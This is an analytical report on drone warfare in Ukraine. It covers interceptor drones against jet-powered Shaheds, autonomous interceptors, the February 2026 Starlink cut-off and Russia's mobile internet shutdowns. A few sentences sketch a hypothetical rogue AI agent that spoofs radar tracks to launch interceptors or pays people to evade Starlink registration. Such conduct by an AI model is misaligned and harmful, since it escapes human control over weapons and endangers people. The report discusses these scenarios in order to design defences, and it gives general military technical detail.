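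Interceptors need so many people because each crew covers a small area. In RUSI's *Four Years On* (2026), Justin Bronk explains that a given drone is unlikely to pass within reach of any one team, so Ukraine needs many teams spread over great depth. A Shahed may fly through hundreds of kilometres of these defences before it reaches its target. Watling doubts that NATO would have the same depth in the Baltic states. A power station defending itself against drones launched nearby would have almost no depth.

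### Numbers, decoys and height

Russia's simplest answer was to launch more drones. On 23 and 24 March 2026 it sent 982 drones and missiles in 24 hours, and Ukraine reported stopping 931, which left 51. Even when defenders intercept most of the drones, the few that get through can cause serious losses. Watling recounts that 75 Gerans once attacked a Patriot battery one after another. The defenders shot down 73, but the attack still damaged the battery, which was the first Patriot loss of the war.

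Large attacks tend to have the lowest hit rates. On the night of 26 December 2025, Russia launched 519 drones and 25 hit, or about 5 percent, while on some days with 100 to 200 drones the share reached 40 to 50 percent. According to Anokhin's analysis, this is probably because large waves contain more decoys and because many of the smaller attacks hit places near the front or the border, which leaves defenders little time to respond. Russia also uses large waves to deplete Ukraine's defences before cruise and ballistic missiles arrive.

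Decoys made up roughly a third to two-fifths of launches last winter. They remain common, and Ukraine's October figures suggest that they absorb much of the defence's effort. *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (Armed Forces of Ukraine, 2026) reports 4,859 Shaheds destroyed. The defence ministry's list for the same month includes 2,688 jet-powered Shaheds, which leaves about 2,170 ordinary ones. The ministry's total for ordinary Shaheds and decoys together is 4,455. If the two releases count the same events, more than half of that total were decoys.

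Once interceptors could reach high altitudes, Russia went back to flying Shaheds low, sometimes at 100 metres. An interceptor commander told Ukrainska Pravda that trees and hills could hide a Shahed from radar even when it was almost overhead. Some Shaheds have a rear-facing camera and swerve when an interceptor approaches, and others have infrared lights to dazzle the interceptor's pilot. An engineer suggested to CEPA that Russia had begun some daytime attacks because sunlight can damage thermal cameras.

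Some Shaheds still got through. By June, defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov was reporting that Ukraine stopped 91 percent of Shaheds, up from 83 percent (Petrov, 2026, *Ukrainian Defence Minister outlines UAV interception gains and capability shortfalls*). Most of those Shaheds flew straight, predictable routes, but reconnaissance drones with a simple automatic swerve sometimes escape their interceptors. A drone controlled by an AI agent that could see the interceptor and choose its own route would be harder to hit, although its airframe would still limit its manoeuvres.

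### Jet engines, June to December 2026

Flying faster helped Shaheds evade interceptors more than swerving did. Russia launched about 350 jet-powered Shaheds in June 2026 and about 1,500 in July, according to Harasym and colleagues, who fault Ukraine's leaders for failing to foresee this. Watling had warned in 2025 that Russia was experimenting with jets and that they would pass too quickly for interceptors to climb to them.

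Suppose a crew can reach targets inside a circle 20 km across. A propeller-driven Shahed flying at 180 km/h takes almost seven minutes to cross it, while a jet-powered one at 500 km/h takes less than two and a half. The crew has to notice the drone, launch and climb in that time. The fastest interceptors typically reach 300 to 400 km/h, so they can't catch the jet-powered version from behind. They have to meet it from the front, which requires earlier and more accurate warning.

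The Associated Press covered the problem in *Jet-powered drones outpace Ukrainian defenses as manufacturers race to build new interceptors* (Kullab and Yurchuk, 2026). The version in Hürriyet Daily News describes a machine-gun crew's night near Kyiv, when a red marker appears on the commander's tablet and somebody shouts, but the drone is already out of range. Skyfall, which makes P1-Sun, also conceded that interceptors were insufficient against jets, according to *How Ukraine tries to intercept Russian drones more effectively — and affordably* (Breaking Defense, 2026). This concession is better evidence than most statements from manufacturers because Skyfall had good reason to say the opposite.

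Ukraine stopped about 55 percent of 2,730 jet-powered drones in September and 66 percent in October. *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week* (Vivdych, 2026) gives the rate for 22 to 28 November as 77 percent. On 6 December the new commander-in-chief, Mykhailo Drapatyi, put it at 80 percent or more, according to *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says* (Fenbert, 2026). He put the rate for ordinary Shaheds at 95 to 100 percent, depending on the weather.

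The number of jets that got through has improved much less than the interception rate, because Russia kept launching more. About 1,230 got through in September. The October figures imply roughly 4,070 launches, of which nearly 1,400 got through. In the November week, 255 got through, which would be about 1,100 over a month. Only about 70 other long-range drones got through that week.

Fighter aircraft account for much of the improvement. Drapatyi said that F-16s shoot down 40 percent of the jet-powered drones that Ukraine destroys. If that held in the November week, they shot down about 50 a day. He also said the fighters were short of air-to-air missiles, and Bronk had warned in the summer that hunting drones was using up the F-16s' flying hours at an unsustainable rate. Surface-to-air missiles, guns, helicopters and interceptor drones account for the other 60 percent, but the published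 figures don't separate them. Russia has thus forced Ukraine to rely again, in part, on the expensive defences that interceptor drones were supposed to conserve.

Ukrainian officials said in October that new interceptors had hit jet drones in tests, but manufacturers thought it could take up to six months to build enough of them and train the pilots. Russia is also developing jet drones that fly at 800 km/h (Mukhina, 2026, *Russia is building jet drones that fly 800 kilometers per hour*). An interceptor designed for today's jet drones may be too slow by the time crews receive it.

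### Interceptors that launch and strike by themselves

Automation could help with the shortages of crews and time. Oleksiy Honcharuk, a former Ukrainian prime minister who advises an interceptor unit, told DroneXL (2026) that he expects walls of interceptors that launch as soon as a radar detects a target. In early 2026 Ukraine was far from that. Phoenix said his pilots mostly flew by hand because AI features "sometimes just aren't working". Another commander wanted more crews and an all-weather interceptor before anyone talked about automating the job.

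Ukraine has made more progress with remote control. A pilot 500 km away reportedly brought down two Shaheds with a Sting. Remote control keeps pilots out of danger and could let them respond wherever an attack comes, but each interceptor still needs a pilot and a working link.

Version 1 of the American Bumblebee drone, which Ukraine already uses, needs a soldier to fly it into the other drone. With version 2, the soldier picks the target and presses a button, and the drone locks on and flies the final attack itself. The soldier still decides whether to attack and which target to hit. SIGNAL Magazine's *Initial Counter-Drone Technologies Deliver a Sting* (2026) reports that soldiers with very little training flew both versions at Fort Bragg on 23 April, at distances of up to 900 metres.

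Those were real tests in front of outside observers, but the magazine gives no hit rates. The soldiers also knew which drone was the target, because the testers had sent it up. The tests therefore showed little about whether the software can tell a hostile drone from a friendly one.

Powerus, a start-up in South Carolina, says it has gone further. In *Powerus unveils fully autonomous drone interceptors* (Terrill, 2026), the company's president, Brett Velicovich, described three models. A person flies Guardian 1 throughout. Guardian 2 launches towards a target that radar has found, but a person steers the final attack and can break it off. Guardian 3, which the company unveiled on 12 October 2026, launches, finds the target and strikes it without a pilot.

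If Guardian 3 works as Velicovich says, people make all their decisions before the attack. They choose when to switch the system on, what area it covers and which radar tracks it treats as threats. The only evidence so far is his own description, without test results. Four days after the unveiling, Williams (2026) reported in *Fast-flying Shahed drones spur new class of interceptors* that Powerus wanted to build a rocket or jet-powered interceptor next, which suggests that Guardian 3 is not suited to stopping the fastest Shaheds.

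An automatic interceptor depends entirely on its radar and recognition software to tell friend from enemy. F-16s, helicopters and volunteers in light aircraft also hunt Shaheds over Ukraine, often at night, so an interceptor could target one of them by mistake. A remote pilot who sees a helicopter on camera can turn the interceptor away, but without a pilot, the software has to recognise the mistake.

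Self-launching interceptors would also be an attractive target for a rogue agent or a person who wants to misuse them. Either could launch them by inserting a false track into the radar data, without touching the drones. Their short battery life limits the harm (a Bumblebee's lasts only 20 to 25 minutes). A better independent stop would be a switch on the launcher that physically cuts its power and can't be overridden by software, but it has to be within reach of someone who knows the launch is a mistake.

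## The Starlink cut-off of February 2026

In February 2026 Ukraine and the American company SpaceX disabled a whole type of Russian drone attack within days. They did not have to find and hit each drone separately, as interceptor crews do, because SpaceX ran the link that the pilots were using.

That link was Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service. A user needs an account and a terminal, which is a flat antenna that connects to satellites in low orbit. The first terminals reached Ukraine in February 2022. By autumn 2025 the country had about 200,000, only half of which had come through official channels, according to *Tethered to Starlink* (Kuragina, 2026).

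### How Russian pilots got onto the network

Starlink has never officially been on sale in Russia and doesn't work there. It did work in much of occupied Ukraine, partly at Ukraine's request, as The Kyiv Independent reported. Khimich (2026) writes in *The untold story of Ukraine's Starlink crisis* that Russian troops were using it for communications by the end of 2023 at the latest. Smugglers brought the terminals in through other countries and activated accounts in the names of front men. From 2024 a shop in the occupied town of Kreminna sold unregistered terminals to soldiers, according to dev.ua, and by 2025 Ukrainian troops were finding them at almost every Russian position.

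Russia began putting Starlink on drones later, and the first trials, in 2024, were not very successful, a former aviation engineer told Euromaidan Press (*Can Starlink block Russian drones?*). Some Shaheds carried terminals from early 2025. In November, Russian units began fitting them to the Molniya, a cheap plywood-and-foam drone that normally flies about 30 km. By January 2026, these Molniyas were hitting vehicles on a main supply road up to 100 km behind the front, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026). In mid-January, Starlink also appeared on the BM-35, a larger one-way attack drone with a reported range of up to 500 km. Its pilot had live video throughout the flight and could chase a moving truck.

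Jamming from the ground did little against this link. Unlike an ordinary drone's antenna, a Starlink antenna faces the sky and receives mainly from the satellite's direction, so it picks up much less from below. Suppose it weakens a ground jammer's signal by a factor of 1,000 relative to the satellite's. By the free-space formula, the jammer's range then shrinks by the square root of 1,000, or about 32. A jammer that could otherwise break the link from 20 km away has to be within about 630 metres, a distance the drone can cover in seconds. Jamming remains possible, and Russia has been working on ways to jam Ukraine's own terminals, but neither side had a reliable method at the start of 2026.

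On 26 January a BM-35 with a Starlink terminal circled over Kyiv for hours. Simon Shuster's investigation for The Atlantic, which DroneXL summarised, describes officials watching one pass beneath their seventh-floor windows. The next day drones hit a passenger train in the Kharkiv region and killed at least five people. Mykhailo Fedorov, who had become defence minister that month, took evidence of the Russian terminals to Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, and asked him to shut off everyone who wasn't on a Ukrainian list.

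### Speed first, then a list

SpaceX began with a speed limit, in force by 31 January, that disconnected any terminal moving too fast. TWZ's *Russian Forces In Ukraine Scramble To Overcome Musk’s Starlink Restrictions* puts the limit at about 75 to 90 km/h, just below the drones' cruising speed. Other accounts give 90 km/h or just over 70 km/h, and SpaceX may have changed the limit.

This rule depends only on how a terminal moves. A terminal in a dugout is stationary, while a BM-35 flies at 150 to 200 km/h, so SpaceX could cut off the drones without knowing who owned each terminal. But the limit didn't affect terminals at Russian command posts, and it also cut off Ukraine's own fast drones and presumably terminals in fast-moving cars. Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who was by then advising Fedorov, apologised to the affected units and called the limit a temporary emergency measure.

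Ukraine compiled a whitelist of approved Starlink terminals, and SpaceX enforced it by cutting off all others. Soldiers registered their terminals through DELTA, the Ukrainian military's digital battlefield system, and civilians registered theirs at post offices and public service centres. SpaceX built the software in a day, according to Shuster. Unregistered terminals across Ukraine stopped working on 4 and 5 February.

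The whitelist lets a terminal work only if somebody in Ukraine has registered it, regardless of who is using it. This was awkward for the Ukrainian army, whose units often bought their own equipment. "Half the stuff is off the books," one service member told Euromaidan Press. Soldiers had resisted earlier attempts to register terminals because they were afraid of losing them. Some Ukrainian military terminals stopped working, and units that registered late had to wait because SpaceX and Ukraine at first updated the list only once a day. According to OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system. Day 1448 of the war*, Beskrestnov said that the great majority had registered in time and that Ukrainian forces had no serious problems, but he is not a neutral witness because he was responsible for the scheme.

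The two rules cover some of each other's gaps. A Russian unit that gets a terminal onto the whitelist can run a command post with it, but the terminal still loses its connection on a fast drone. Ukraine's fast drones needed an exemption from the speed limit. They got it through Starshield, the military version of Starlink, which SpaceX provides mainly under contracts with the Pentagon. In Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026), a drone specialist at a Ukrainian charity explains that special accounts identified military users and lifted the limit for them. In February only a few thousand terminals had such accounts.

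### What Russia lost

Starlink traffic in Ukraine fell by about 75 percent on 4 February and then stayed at 25 to 30 percent of its earlier level, according to Militarnyi's *In Ukraine, Starlink Data Traffic Drops 75% After Russian Army Disconnection*, which cites the network-analysis firm Kentik and the internet company Cloudflare. The figure covers every user in the country, including Ukrainians who hadn't registered. Those Ukrainians could register and reconnect within days, so Russian users probably account for most of the drop, which lasted for weeks.

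Beskrestnov called the result a disaster for the Russians. More convincingly, the pro-war Russian correspondent Alexander Sladkov wrote that control over parts of the front had "rolled back to 2022", according to The Insider's *No connection*. Russia's deputy defence minister denied that the drone forces had suffered at all. Kolomychenko (2026), in *How Will the Loss of Starlink and Telegram Impact Russia’s Military?*, expected "inconvenience and inefficiency" but no collapse of command, because Russian troops still had military radios and cables. That forecast seems about right. A Ukrainian battalion officer told Post (2026), in *‘Don’t believe in fairy tales’*, that Russian drone pilots now had to pass on information by radio, where he could intercept it.

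The evidence that Russian assaults slowed is weaker than it looks. Ukraine's General Staff recorded 338 combat engagements on 1 February and no more than 200 on any day of the following week. The average for January and February was about 180 a day, so the 1 February figure was unusually high. The fall also began two days before the unregistered terminals stopped working.

The effect on drones was clearer. Russia's Rubicon units had been publishing videos of strikes far behind the front since late 2025. They posted none in the first weeks of February, and Ukrainian soldiers in the Dnipropetrovsk region noticed that the Molniya drones attacking their supply routes had disappeared. The lack of videos is indirect evidence, but it fits what the soldiers saw. The Institute for the Study of War concluded on 23 February that the cut-off was already weakening long-range strikes. It did not expect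 the cut-off to stop attacks closer to the front, where Russia had fibre-optic drones and glide bombs.

### How much of the Ukrainian advance was due to Starlink

Many people credited the cut-off for Ukraine's advance in mid-February. An AFP analysis in Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Made Fastest Battlefield Gain in 2.5 years Last Week* put that advance at 201 square kilometres in five days, the fastest since June 2023. According to the version of AFP's report carried by BSS, Bangladesh's news agency, Kyiv and military analysts agreed that Russia had controlled only 72 of those square kilometres and had only claimed the other 129. A more cautious estimate put the whole advance at 49 square kilometres. One Ukrainian soldier told Gwara Media that some of the villages in the news had been free for two months.

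There were other causes too. Ukraine had moved large forces to the area. Around 9 February, Russia's internet censor began slowing Telegram, the messaging app that Russian units used to share coordinates and drone video, so the troops lost two systems within a week. The Starlink cut-off applied along the entire front, yet OSW describes Russian gains elsewhere that same week, near Sloviansk, Kupiansk and Druzhkivka.

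Interfax-Ukraine reported that a senior NATO official credited the Starlink block with "at least some" of the success. The Institute for the Study of War called the counterattacks an opportunistic response to favourable conditions. The cut-off probably slowed the Russian reaction in one area to an attack by Ukrainian troops who were already nearby. It did not win the ground by itself, or Ukraine would have advanced in more than one place.

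### Getting back onto the whitelist

Russia's most direct workaround was to have Ukrainians register terminals for it. In February Ukraine's security service, the SSU, detained a couple who had allegedly agreed to do this for $30 a terminal. Russians also pressed the families of prisoners of war to register terminals in their names.

Ukrainian hackers exploited the demand by offering fake registration services on Telegram. In one week, Russian soldiers gave them the positions of 2,420 terminals. The soldiers also paid almost $6,000 for the service.

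The schemes grew over the summer. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s security service breaks up two schemes registering Starlink terminals for Russia* (2026) describes a network in Kyiv that activated 76 terminals with fake passports and the unwitting help of a postal worker. In July the SSU arrested a man in Dnipro who it says had registered more than 1,000 terminals through straw buyers, and it blocked all of those terminals. A case in August involved 27 terminals in the front-line city of Izium. 24 Канал's *Намеревался активировать 148 терминалов* (2026) reported on 14 October the arrest of an 18-year-old accused of trying to activate 148.

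These are allegations, and they cover only the schemes that the SSU found. Still, 1,000 terminals is a lot compared with the 2,420 whose users were desperate enough to fall for a fake registration service. Khimich argues that a network open to millions of civilians can never reliably keep out people who want to misuse it. He is right about command posts, but his argument doesn't hold for fast drones, because the speed limit also applies to registered civilian terminals.

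The recruitment happened largely online, through channels offering easy money, and the recruits then handed over account details. An AI agent with some money could also pay people to lend their names, so a whitelist that relies on real names gives little protection against it.

### Relays, dishes and Russian satellites

Other replacements arrived quickly but were worse. By 9 February, according to Beskrestnov, Russia was sending large numbers of its own satellite terminals to the front and using mesh networks more, in which each radio or drone passes the signal on to the next. A mesh can steer a group of Shaheds, but it overloads when it carries many video feeds at once. Russian units also set up chains of directional antennas, known as radio bridges, and laid cables and field telephone lines. Ukrainian drones attacked the antennas and the people installing the lines.

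The Russian terminals used the Yamal and Express satellites, in geostationary orbit about 36,000 km up. Video from a drone takes roughly a quarter of a second to reach the pilot over such a link, and the pilot's command takes as long to return. A drone flying at 180 km/h covers about 24 metres in that half-second. The dishes were also too bulky for small drones. Soldiers complained that wind and snow knocked the dishes out of position, that the dishes made command posts easy to spot, and that the connection was often only good enough for a text message.

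Rassvet, Russia's planned equivalent of Starlink, had no satellites in orbit in February. Only 16 had been built, far too few for continuous coverage. In the autumn, UNITED24 Media's *Russia Is Reshaping Air Warfare With AI Drones That Hunt Without GPS* (2026) still described Russia as building its own network. For Shaheds, the usual alternative to Starlink was a SIM card for a Ukrainian mobile network.

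Basic communications thus returned within about a week, though they were slower and easier to intercept. Ukrainians estimated that Russia would need up to six months to rebuild its chains of command. After six months, Euromaidan Press still described Russian use of Starlink as "significantly constrained". Russia seems mostly not to have regained the ability to steer cheap drones by live video 100 km or more behind the front. The Molniyas that Beskrestnov warned about in November were controlled through cables, which limit them to a much shorter range. Nobody has published a count of Starlink-guided flights before and after the cut-off, so this judgement rests on reports from soldiers and analysts.

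### One company's switch

SpaceX could have acted much earlier. An American engineer serving with Ukraine's Azov forces told Euromaidan Press that the company knows where every terminal is and which account it belongs to. Yet Russian troops used the network for more than two years, and Shaheds carried terminals for about a year, before SpaceX introduced the speed limit. Once Fedorov asked, the job took about a week, which suggests the obstacle was not mainly technical.

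Ukraine shares some of the blame. Where the two armies' positions overlapped, SpaceX couldn't tell from location alone which side was using a terminal. Only Ukraine could supply a list of Ukrainian terminals, and its soldiers had been reluctant to help compile one.

The case for such a switch is strong. The cut-off worked along the whole front at once, against a link that jammers could hardly affect, and nobody had to find the drones first. It would work equally well if an AI agent in a data centre were flying the drones, because the provider doesn't need to know whether a person or a program is sending the commands. It would not stop a drone whose onboard model could fly it without the link.

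The case against leaving SpaceX in control of the cut-off became much stronger on 14 October 2026, when Ukrainian drones with Starshield terminals began losing their connections above a certain speed. The February limit had been a favour to Ukraine, as Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) points out, but now a similar limit was hurting it. The threshold varied at first, then settled at about 160 km/h, half the usual speed of some drones. According to Kuragina, one open-source count of hits on Russian equipment was 71 percent below the previous month's average on the first day. Air defence suffered less. NV's *ISW finds Ukraine’s jet-drone defenses remain strong despite Starshield problems* (2026) reports that the interception rate for jet-powered drones fell only from 77 to about 74 percent, probably in part because fighter jets were shooting down many of them.

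It remains unclear who ordered the limit. *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites two American officials and a Western one who said the order came from inside the White House, which was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian refineries. A senior US official denied that the president had asked for it. Musk said only the US government could make such decisions, but The Wall Street Journal reported that he gave the order himself, according to Altman's *Ukraine Says Starshield Disruptions Are Back As U.S. Negotiators Meet With Putin* (2026). The service recovered on 24 October. On 12 November President Zelenskyy said the limit was back, and SpaceX replied that nothing had changed. Zelenskyy was still complaining on 24 November.

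According to sources cited by Reuters, Musk had already ordered Starlink shut down during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in autumn 2022 because he feared a Russian nuclear response. But the October dispute shows that government control would not be enough, since the government may have been the one that wanted Ukraine slowed down. Ukraine's main problem was that someone could change the setting overnight without giving a reason, and Ukraine had nowhere to appeal. Public rules on who may request a cut-off, what evidence they need, and how a user can challenge it would have helped more than a change of owner.

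Kuragina reports that Ukraine would need years to build an independent satellite network, and that the country's most realistic option is to combine several kinds of communication link with more autonomous drones. A provider that cuts off service unpredictably therefore gives even legitimate customers a reason to build drones that nobody can switch off.

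## Russia's mobile internet shutdowns

Long before SpaceX cut them off from Starlink, Russian drones were also using Ukraine's mobile phone network. The network covers most places Russia would want to attack, and a modem with a SIM card is lighter and cheaper than a satellite terminal. In June 2025 Ukrainian drones used Russia's mobile network in the same way. By then Russia had begun switching off mobile internet for its citizens, at first for hours or days at a time. A year later, restricted service was normal in much of the country.

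### SIM cards in Shaheds

Late in 2023 Ukrainians found a SIM card from Kyivstar, a Ukrainian mobile operator, in a downed Shahed drone. According to Ukrainska Pravda's *SIM card of Ukrainian operator found in Shahed drone* (2023), the card let Russian forces track the drone and change its flight path. Help Net Security's *Public mobile networks are being weaponized for combat drone operations* summarises a later study by Enea, a telecoms security company, of how this use developed. At first the drones sent back only their position, which showed the Russians where Ukraine was shooting them down. By early 2024 some were sending video, and later that year Russian pilots were reportedly steering smaller drones over the network.

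Ukraine has targeted the SIM cards that Russian drones carry. In United24 Media's *Russia uses SIM cards in attack drones*, Jack Watling of RUSI says there is "something rather suspicious" about a phone travelling at 350 km/h, and that an operator working closely with the security services can cut off that one card. Russia kept changing the cards it used. A Ukrainian forensic expert cited in Militarnyi's *Russia Equips Shahed-136 Drones With Mobile Communication Modules* found Kyivstar cards first, then Kazakh ones, then unmarked Russian ones. Ukrinform's *Russian Shahed drones equipped with SIM cards whose roaming blocked in Ukraine* reports that Ukraine blocked roaming for the Russian cards, but that they can still connect through Polish or Romanian operators near those borders. Ukraine has also considered restricting SIM card sales, which Serhii Beskrestnov said would be politically difficult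 (United24 Media's *How Russia's mother drones are forcing new surveillance laws in Ukraine*).

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SSU, attacked bombers at Russian airbases as far away as Siberia, using small quadcopters that had crossed Russia in trucks. Planning took more than 18 months, according to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*. The SSU's own account, *‘Spider Web’ is the result of a unique symbiosis between human intelligence*, describes a front company in Chelyabinsk that rented offices near the local branch of the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The company bought five trucks and hired Russian drivers, who apparently did not know what they were carrying. The 150 drones were hidden under the false roofs of wooden cabins, where a built-in power supply kept them charged. The Ukrainian agents had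 left Russia before the drivers set off for the airbases.

The drivers parked near the bases, at filling stations and in lay-bys. The roofs opened by remote command and 117 drones took off. Pilots in Ukraine steered them over Russia's 4G network, where the signals were hard to pick out from ordinary phone traffic, as CEPA's *Ukraine attack the spider's web still needs humans* explains. The long-distance connection had a noticeable delay, so the autopilot kept each drone steady between commands. Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, inferred from the published videos that the autopilot flew to a preset point, where a pilot took over and chose an aircraft to hit. The drones flew at about 10 metres per second, a quarter of their top speed, which fits a person steering over a delayed connection.

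The operation therefore needed a link only when the roofs opened and when a pilot chose a target and flew the drone into it. In between, the autopilot could fly the drone alone. The SSU said that drones that lost their connection continued along preset routes and used AI to finish the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Spiderweb operation*. CSIS found no public confirmation that any drone struck this way. Weaver adds that the drones took off at intervals, whereas fully autonomous ones could have launched together and given the defenders no time to react.

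A drone launched 3 km from a bomber and flying at 10 metres per second arrives in five minutes. Russia might have cut the network in time to hinder the later drones. To stop the first ones, it would have had to cut the network before the roofs opened, when Russia did not know an attack was coming. Watling's method would not have helped either, because 10 metres per second is 36 km/h, and a phone in a car can move at the same speed. Five days after the attack, Weaver predicted that Russia would need to be able to disable mobile networks near every possible target without notice, and that false alarms would disrupt civilian life.

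The SSU claimed to have hit 41 aircraft. In the first days, Weaver could find independent confirmation of only 13, and open-source analysts later put the number above 20. A fifth base escaped attack because the munitions exploded on the way there, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025).

### From Victory Day to the whole country

In early May 2025, about a month before Spiderweb, the Russian authorities restricted mobile internet in Moscow and many other regions around the Victory Day holiday. The operation therefore cannot have been the original cause of the shutdowns, but they spread rapidly after it. Na Svyazi ("In Touch"), a Russian project that collects users' complaints and checks them with technical tools, counted 69 shutdowns in May, 662 in June and 2,099 in July, according to Meduza's *Russia saw record 2,099 mobile Internet shutdowns in July, researchers say* (2025).

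The Insider's *We’re back to good old text messages* describes how the shutdowns happened. A regional emergency headquarters would declare a drone threat and write to the mobile operators, or the authorities would block traffic through filtering equipment already installed on the networks. Almost any official from a city mayor upwards could order a shutdown, and nobody had clear guidance on when to restore service. Sometimes one operator's service went down while a competitor's kept working.

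Central Moscow lost mobile internet on 5 March 2026 and got it back on 24 March. St Petersburg lost it on 9 March. Human Rights Watch's *Russia internet shutdowns escalate* (2026) records that people could not use taxi apps, maps or many card machines. When opponents tried to organise protests for 29 March, the authorities in at least 40 cities banned them, giving reasons that included Covid, snow and tree inspections.

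### What the counts and costs measure

Several regions on The Insider's list had exactly 21 shutdowns in the first 21 days of July 2025, so Na Svyazi seems to count each region at most once a day. If so, July's total means about 68 regions had some kind of outage on an average day. The count measures how widely the shutdowns had spread, but not how long they lasted or how many people they affected. Most of the shutdowns were partial.

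By this measure, the shutdowns levelled off at about 1,700 a month in the autumn (Goble, 2026, *Mobile Internet Switched Off across Russia Almost 12,000 Times in 2025*). *Map shows scale of Russia's growing internet crackdown* (Pedler, 2026) reports that Amnezia, a company that provides a virtual private network (VPN) for getting round censorship, recorded only 80 incidents between 15 September and 20 October 2026. Amnezia must be using a much narrower definition of a shutdown, because other Russian monitors found restrictions in 59 regions on 21 September alone.

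The best-known cost estimate is from Top10VPN, a website that reviews VPNs and campaigns against shutdowns. Its survey *The Cost of Internet Shutdowns in 2025* puts Russia's losses for the year at $11.9 billion. The Moscow Times' *Widespread Mobile Internet Outages Are Lawful and Needed for Security, Kremlin Says* (2026) gives the total duration of those shutdowns as 37,166 hours. This is more than the 8,760 hours in a year because Top10VPN counts overlapping outages in different regions separately. It also merges similar local outages, so it lists 57 shutdowns where Na Svyazi lists nearly 12,000.

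Top10VPN estimated the losses with a calculator from the monitoring group NetBlocks. The calculator uses general economic statistics and the length and extent of an outage, not company accounts. About $3.73 billion of the total appears to be for the throttling of Western websites, which has no obvious connection with drones. That leaves around $8.2 billion for everything else, including any blocks on social media.

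The Internet Protection Society, a Russian anti-censorship group, estimated that mobile outages cost Moscow 4.8 billion roubles ($60 million) a day at their peak. Because the outages were intermittent, it put the losses in April 2026 at 1 billion roubles ($12 million) a day, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Even the lower amount would buy 4,000 interceptor drones a day at Ukrainian prices. Businesses bear this loss, and the officials who order the shutdowns pay almost none of it.

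During the shutdowns, shops that relied on mobile internet could not sell milk or water, even for cash, because the system that checks the labels on those goods needs a connection. Small pharmacies closed for the same reason. Euronews' *Russia's internet shutdowns push state firms back to landlines* (2026) reported in October that state companies were returning to landline phones.

Shutdowns also block warnings about drones. On 1 July 2025, drones hit the Kupol factory in Izhevsk, killing three people and injuring 35. No siren sounded, a separate failure that made phone warnings more important, but residents could not read the warnings on Telegram because mobile internet was down. *Russia's internet shutdowns disrupt warnings about incoming drone attacks* (Antoniuk, 2026) quotes Na Svyazi's conclusion that the restrictions "did not knock the drones off course".

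### Whether the shutdowns stopped drones

A regional official told The Insider that shutdowns were "a fairly effective" defence against drones. Sergei Tovkach, who runs a Russian drone company, went further and falsely claimed that drones had stopped hitting their targets. A Ukrainian open-source group counted 11 successful strikes in April 2025 and 21 in May. Military reports put the number for the first 18 days of June at 15 or more, a rate of at least 25 a month. Shutdowns may still have prevented some strikes, because Ukraine may have launched more drones over this period.

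The Insider's *Russia shut down mobile internet 200 times in May and June* compared the shutdowns with reported attacks between 1 May and 18 June 2025. It found that 78 of the 200 shutdowns, or 39 percent, coincided with an attack, though the outlet later put the share at about half. In 26 of the regions with shutdowns, nobody had reported any drones.

This comparison is good evidence that officials cut the internet far more often than drones arrived, but weaker evidence that they acted in bad faith. Russian Election Monitor's *Internet Down, Voting On* (2026) suggests that the authorities may have acted in advance to protect factories and military sites, and after Spiderweb a surprise attack in Siberia was plausible. The comparison also doesn't show what happened to the drones when a shutdown did coincide with an attack.

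Mikhail Klimarev, who heads the Internet Protection Society, thinks the policy is based on a mistake. He told The Insider that military airfields have barely any mobile coverage, so Ukraine could not have used it to guide drones. He is probably wrong about Spiderweb. Enea's study cites measurements of 4G coverage near the bases, and the drones' manufacturer told NV's *Cobweb drone maker reveals how Ukraine's strike operation evolved from Moscow plan* that the company called the project Osa LTE, after the 4G standard. Klimarev is more convincing when he says officials came to trust shutdowns because "they cut the internet, and the drone didn't come," though perhaps no drone had been on its way.

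Most long-range drones can operate without a phone network, which is a larger problem for the shutdowns. A drone with a refinery's coordinates can fly there by satellite navigation, and Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine's defence ministry explains how AI-enabled drones are disrupting Russian logistics* (2026) describes Ukrainian drones that find their position from landmarks and lock onto targets by themselves. Cutting the network deprives the attacker of live video, reports on where drones are being lost, and the chance to change the target in flight. That matters little for a strike on a refinery and most for an attack like Spiderweb, in which each pilot had to pick out one parked aircraft.

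Bob Tollast, a land warfare expert at RUSI, made much the same point in RUSI's *Russians feel strain of Putin's war with mobile internet shutdowns* (2026). He called the shutdowns "quite a desperate tactic" and said Russia has to black out large areas to keep a drone off the network. By June 2026 pro-war reporters and regional governors were objecting too, according to The Irish Times' *‘Nothing works’* (2026), though they complained about the disruption in general.

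The Bryansk region, on the route from Ukraine to Moscow, offers a rough test of the shutdowns. By July 2026 it had some of the heaviest internet restrictions in Russia, but Ukrainian drones were still reaching Moscow. Ukrainska Pravda's *Reaching Moscow* (2026) attributes the difficulty of crossing the region to its radars, which detected drones early and let Russian forces coordinate their interception. The Russian lawyer Sarkis Darbinyan, a critic of the shutdowns, told Antoniuk that they "certainly" reduce attacks to some extent but are no panacea, and that attacks had become more numerous. His assessment seems the fairest given the evidence so far. Shutdowns probably hinder a minority of drones, but nobody has published figures showing how large that minority is.

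### Drone defence or political control

The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, says the restrictions are lawful and protect citizens. OSW's *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026) calls the security argument largely a pretext for isolating Russians from independent news and from one another. Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026) describes the shutdowns as an early test of Chinese-style digital isolation, but says the leaders' fears for their own safety may have played a part.

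The geography of the shutdowns now better fits the Kremlin's claim that they defend against drones. In July 2025, Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Going dark* (2025) noted that Belgorod, on the Ukrainian border, had fewer shutdowns than Yakutia, more than 5,000 km from the fighting. A year later, the border regions were the most restricted in the country.

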